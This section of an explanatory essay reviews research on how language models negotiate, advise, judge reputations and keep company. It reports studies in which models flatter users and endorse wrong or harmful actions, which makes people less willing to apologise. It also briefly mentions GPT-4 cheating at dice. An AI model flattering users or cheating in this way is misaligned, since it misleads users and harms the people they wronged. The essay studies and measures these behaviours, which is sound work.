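The method isn't ready for general use. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, all three attempts with a model from another family failed, and the games had only two players. Still, the results show that training can produce an agent that neither gives in nor grabs everything.

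### Bargaining skill and what people expect

An agent can also get a poor deal without being kind. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this information and often responded to it, but they didn't reliably ask for something valuable in return for their concessions. The final deals depended heavily on the opening offers. Requiring agents to state what they wanted for each concession made individual moves look more strategic but didn't make the deals more efficient.

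Cosentino and colleagues' results suggest that if Mara's agent gives up two days of holiday and gets nothing in return, it may have failed to use the information it had when deciding what to ask for, though an observer might call it accommodating. Making the agent less willing to concede wouldn't necessarily help, since an agent that rarely concedes can also miss a good trade.

People may also want a model acting for them to be more selfish than others consider acceptable. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou asked 2,658 people, in representative samples from the UK and US, to guess how most others would judge certain decisions. In the first experiment, either a person or a model acting for that person divided £10 between the person and a stranger. An equal split was the most acceptable choice in both cases.

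People judged the model's decision more harshly than a person's for every split that gave the stranger between nothing and £7. On a scale from −1 to 1, the difference was about 0.10 when the stranger got nothing, 0.21 when they got £4 and 0.20 for an equal split. Niszczota and Antoniou emphasise that the difference is larger for selfish splits than for generous ones. But people also rated the model lower for splitting the money equally, so some may object to a machine making the decision at all.

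In the second experiment, people considered it no less appropriate for a model to refuse an offer than for a person. But they found it more acceptable to turn down a model's offer than a person's, especially when the offer was generous, perhaps because they suspected a trick.

An agent that offers fair terms and refuses unfair ones, a strategy close to tit-for-tat, would therefore meet most people's expectations. But the participants were judging as observers. Someone whose own £10 is at stake may prefer an agent that keeps £7 of it, so a company should ask its customers what they want and consider separately what the other party is owed.

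### Kindness to the user and benefit to others

An adviser's kindness can harm someone who isn't in the conversation. Suppose Mara presents Tom's idea as her own and then asks a chatbot whether that was wrong. A reply that she was under pressure and had no choice would be kind to her. Advice to tell the boss that the idea was Tom's would benefit him, and perhaps Mara too in the long run, but she may not enjoy reading it.

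Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how often models give sycophantic replies and how those replies affect people. Sycophancy here means excessive agreement with users or approval of their actions. The researchers gave 11 models three sets of messages and counted the replies that endorsed the user's actions.

On general advice requests, the models' endorsement rate was about 48 percentage points above the human rate of 39%. The models endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of harmful or dishonest statements. They also sided with 51% of the people whom Reddit forum users had voted in the wrong. The Decoder describes one such case, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's "intention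 to clean up" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues sum up these results as models endorsing users' actions "49% more often" than people. This seems to be the average of the three figures, so it is best read as percentage points. A relative increase can't be calculated for the forum posts because the human rate there was zero. It was zero because the researchers chose only posts where the vote went against the writer. A single human adviser would sometimes have sided with the writer too.

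### What flattery does to an apology

Three experiments with 2,405 people tested the effects. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where other people had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a model over eight turns. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows the difference that the flattering reply made:

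| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effect is smallest in the most realistic situation, but half a point is still a lot for one short conversation. In their messages to the other person, 50% of participants apologised or admitted fault after flattery, compared with 75% after criticism. Neither a warmer tone nor a label identifying the reply as AI made a significant difference to either rating. Participants also rated the flattering replies as better and trusted their source more.

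The experiments can't show how much of the difference flattery caused, because the other group received criticism. The criticism may have made people more willing to apologise, while the flattery had little effect. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering model with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. A single flattering conversation about a conflict didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that part of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the other model's criticism. But the two teams measured different things, and if people hear a neutral reply as approval, the neutral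 model may have been slightly flattering too. Either way, a model that gently disagrees when a user is in the wrong seems to lead to more apologies than one that doesn't.

Flattery may come from the same tendency as models' preference for positive lines in SocialEval. A model that picks the pleasant line when it plays Mara could also pick the pleasant answer when Mara asks it for advice. Nobody has tested whether the same models do both. If they do, a high score for friendly behaviour could be a sign that a model will flatter people who ask it for advice.

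### Keeping company

Companion models talk to the same person for weeks, so small effects have time to build up. In a three-week study of 1,364 people by Ibrahim and colleagues, most participants discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging model every other day. By the end, those with the flattering model rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They didn't spend less time with other people. The flattering model made them feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did, and this seems to account for much of the lower satisfaction.

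The difference is small, and three weeks is a short time. But the flattering model may sell better. When another 500 people tried all three kinds of model without knowing which was which, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging model more often valued its objectivity. A company that relies on customers' ratings could therefore conclude that flattering models make good companions.

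### Judging between people

A mediator has a duty to both sides, so it can't simply be kind to whoever is speaking. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* puts a model in this role and has it work out each party's interests from a short conversation. A model that endorses each user's account of a quarrel would tell both they were right.

Mediators also have to judge people's conduct. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help another person, and asked whether the one who helped or refused deserved a good or a bad reputation. Nearly all the models agreed that helping a good person is good and refusing to help one is bad. They disagreed when the person who needed help had a bad reputation. For example, if Tom is known for stealing ideas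 and Mara refuses to help him, some models approve of her refusal and others don't.

Pires and colleagues then calculated what would happen in a simulated population of 100 people who all judged each other by one rule and copied whichever behaviour paid best. Helping someone was worth five times what it cost the helper. All four rules below treat conduct towards good people in the same way:

| Rule | Helping a bad person | Refusing a bad person | Share of cooperation |
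|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing, two rules that approve of every kind act. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, which produces the most cooperation even though it condemns people for helping wrongdoers.

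The ranking depends on everyone agreeing about who is good. When the simulated people formed their own opinions, Llama 3.3 70B's rule led to almost no cooperation, while rules close to image scoring still worked fairly well. No real people took part, and a whole population is unlikely to adopt one chatbot's judgments. But a company that used a single model to rate sellers or drivers would come closer to that situation than a person asking for occasional advice would.

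Telling a model to aim for cooperation doesn't reliably help. When Pires and colleagues instructed models to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image scoring, which does worse than simple standing when reputations are public. Nearly all the models' judgments also varied with the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested, and varied even more with the situation. A model acting as a mediator could therefore treat a person's refusal differently because of their name, which would be unfair even if the model sounded kind.

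### When the gap is a good thing

Most people don't want their assistant to be as good at manipulation as a human. The models' low induction scores in SocialEval are reassuring for a companion that talks to lonely people every night or an adviser with access to someone's bank account, though a novelist or a trainer might see them as a defect.

Most uses of models don't require a perfect imitation of human cruelty. A helpline that trains volunteers may want a model to play a rude and evasive caller, but the model doesn't need to be able to break a volunteer's confidence. Researchers who study manipulation can use actors, scripts or a restricted model without changing the ordinary chatbot. Simulated people vary less than real people, which is a problem for forecasts. This is a reason to use human participants for forecasting rather than to make every chatbot more selfish.

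How reassuring the gap is depends on whether models are unable or unwilling to manipulate people. Models newer than those SocialEval tested may already have the skill, and a different instruction or further training might overcome reluctance. Neither inability nor reluctance to manipulate rules out other kinds of dishonesty, such as GPT-4's cheating at dice.

A model's reluctance is therefore welcome, but its users shouldn't depend on that reluctance for protection. For example, Mara's bank should still require her approval for large transfers, even if her assistant has never tried to talk her into one.

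### What to measure before relying on a model

A deployer, meaning whoever puts a model to work in one of these roles, should test the behaviour that matters there:

| Role | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Research participant | Averages, differences between individuals, and reactions to others, compared with human data | The average is right but nobody is consistently selfish |
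| Policy forecast | Predicted effects of past policies that the model hasn't read about | The direction is right but the size or ranking is wrong |
| Practice partner | How well people do afterwards with an unfamiliar human opponent | People improve only against the model |
| Negotiator or buyer | Value gained for the principal against fair, stubborn and deceptive partners | Results collapse when the partner lies or persists |
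| Adviser | Endorsement of users who are in the wrong, and what users do afterwards | Users like the advice but stop apologising |
| Mediator | Judgments when the parties' names or the order of their accounts change | The first or most recent speaker usually wins |
| Companion | Users' satisfaction with other relationships over months | Users prefer the model and value their friends less |

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) suggests four useful measures for models used as negotiators: how often they reach a deal, how many rounds it takes, what share of the possible joint gains they achieve, and how much of that share remains after accounting for delay. A deployer should also record how the two sides divided the gains, because an agent that always reaches a deal quickly may be doing so by conceding everything.

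The test partners should include one that learns. GPT-OSS-120B's weakness in the coin game appeared only after a partner had trained against it for about 50 steps, so a fixed list of hostile messages might have missed the problem. An agent can also be too aggressive, so the deployer should check that it doesn't lie or take advantage of a trusting partner, even when its principal asks it to.

Models that give advice need to be tested on both sides of a quarrel. A researcher could write up the quarrel over Tom's idea from Mara's point of view and then from Tom's, using the same facts. If the model tells Mara that she did nothing wrong and tells Tom that he has every right to be angry, it is agreeing with whoever asks. A consistent answer could still be wrong, so some quarrels should be ones where people from different backgrounds largely agree about who was at fault. The researcher could also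 ask real users, a few weeks after they sought advice, whether they had apologised, and ask the other person whether the apology had helped.
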